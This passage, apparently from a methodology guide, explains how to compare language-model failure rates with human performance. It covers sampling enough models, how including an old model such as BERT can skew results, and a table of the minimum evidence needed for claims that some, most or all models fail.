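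A comparison between language models and people needs enough of both. If failure rates vary as much from model to model as from person to person, then in a study of five models and 100 people, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of models. Doubling the number of people would narrow the margin of error by about 1%, while doubling the number of models would narrow it by about 28%.

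The choice of models can also decide the result. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested whether people and models could give the correct forms of made-up words. People did significantly better than the models across all the languages when the analysis included BERT, a model from 2018. The researchers sensibly made the comparison without BERT as well, since one old model can pull down the average of a small group.

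### Minimum evidence for each claim

The numbers in the table apply only if the tester chose the models without regard to their results and decided in advance what rate counts as failing. Models from one family count as one model unless the tester can show that they behave independently.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some model fails this way | One recorded configuration, a failure confirmed against outside evidence, and items on which no failure is expected | The failure turns out to be a mistake in the answer key or the counting |
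| Most models in a stated class do | Failure in 5 of 5, 9 of 10 or 15 of 20 families, and a result that survives the removal of any one developer | Good evidence that at least half of the class doesn't fail |
| All models in a stated class do | A test of every model on a dated list, or a proof whose assumptions hold for the finished models | One model in the class that doesn't fail |
| Models fail more often than people or other software | The same items, conditions and marking for several model families and for a group of people or programs, with an interval that allows for variation within each group | The gap disappears under equal conditions or with other models |
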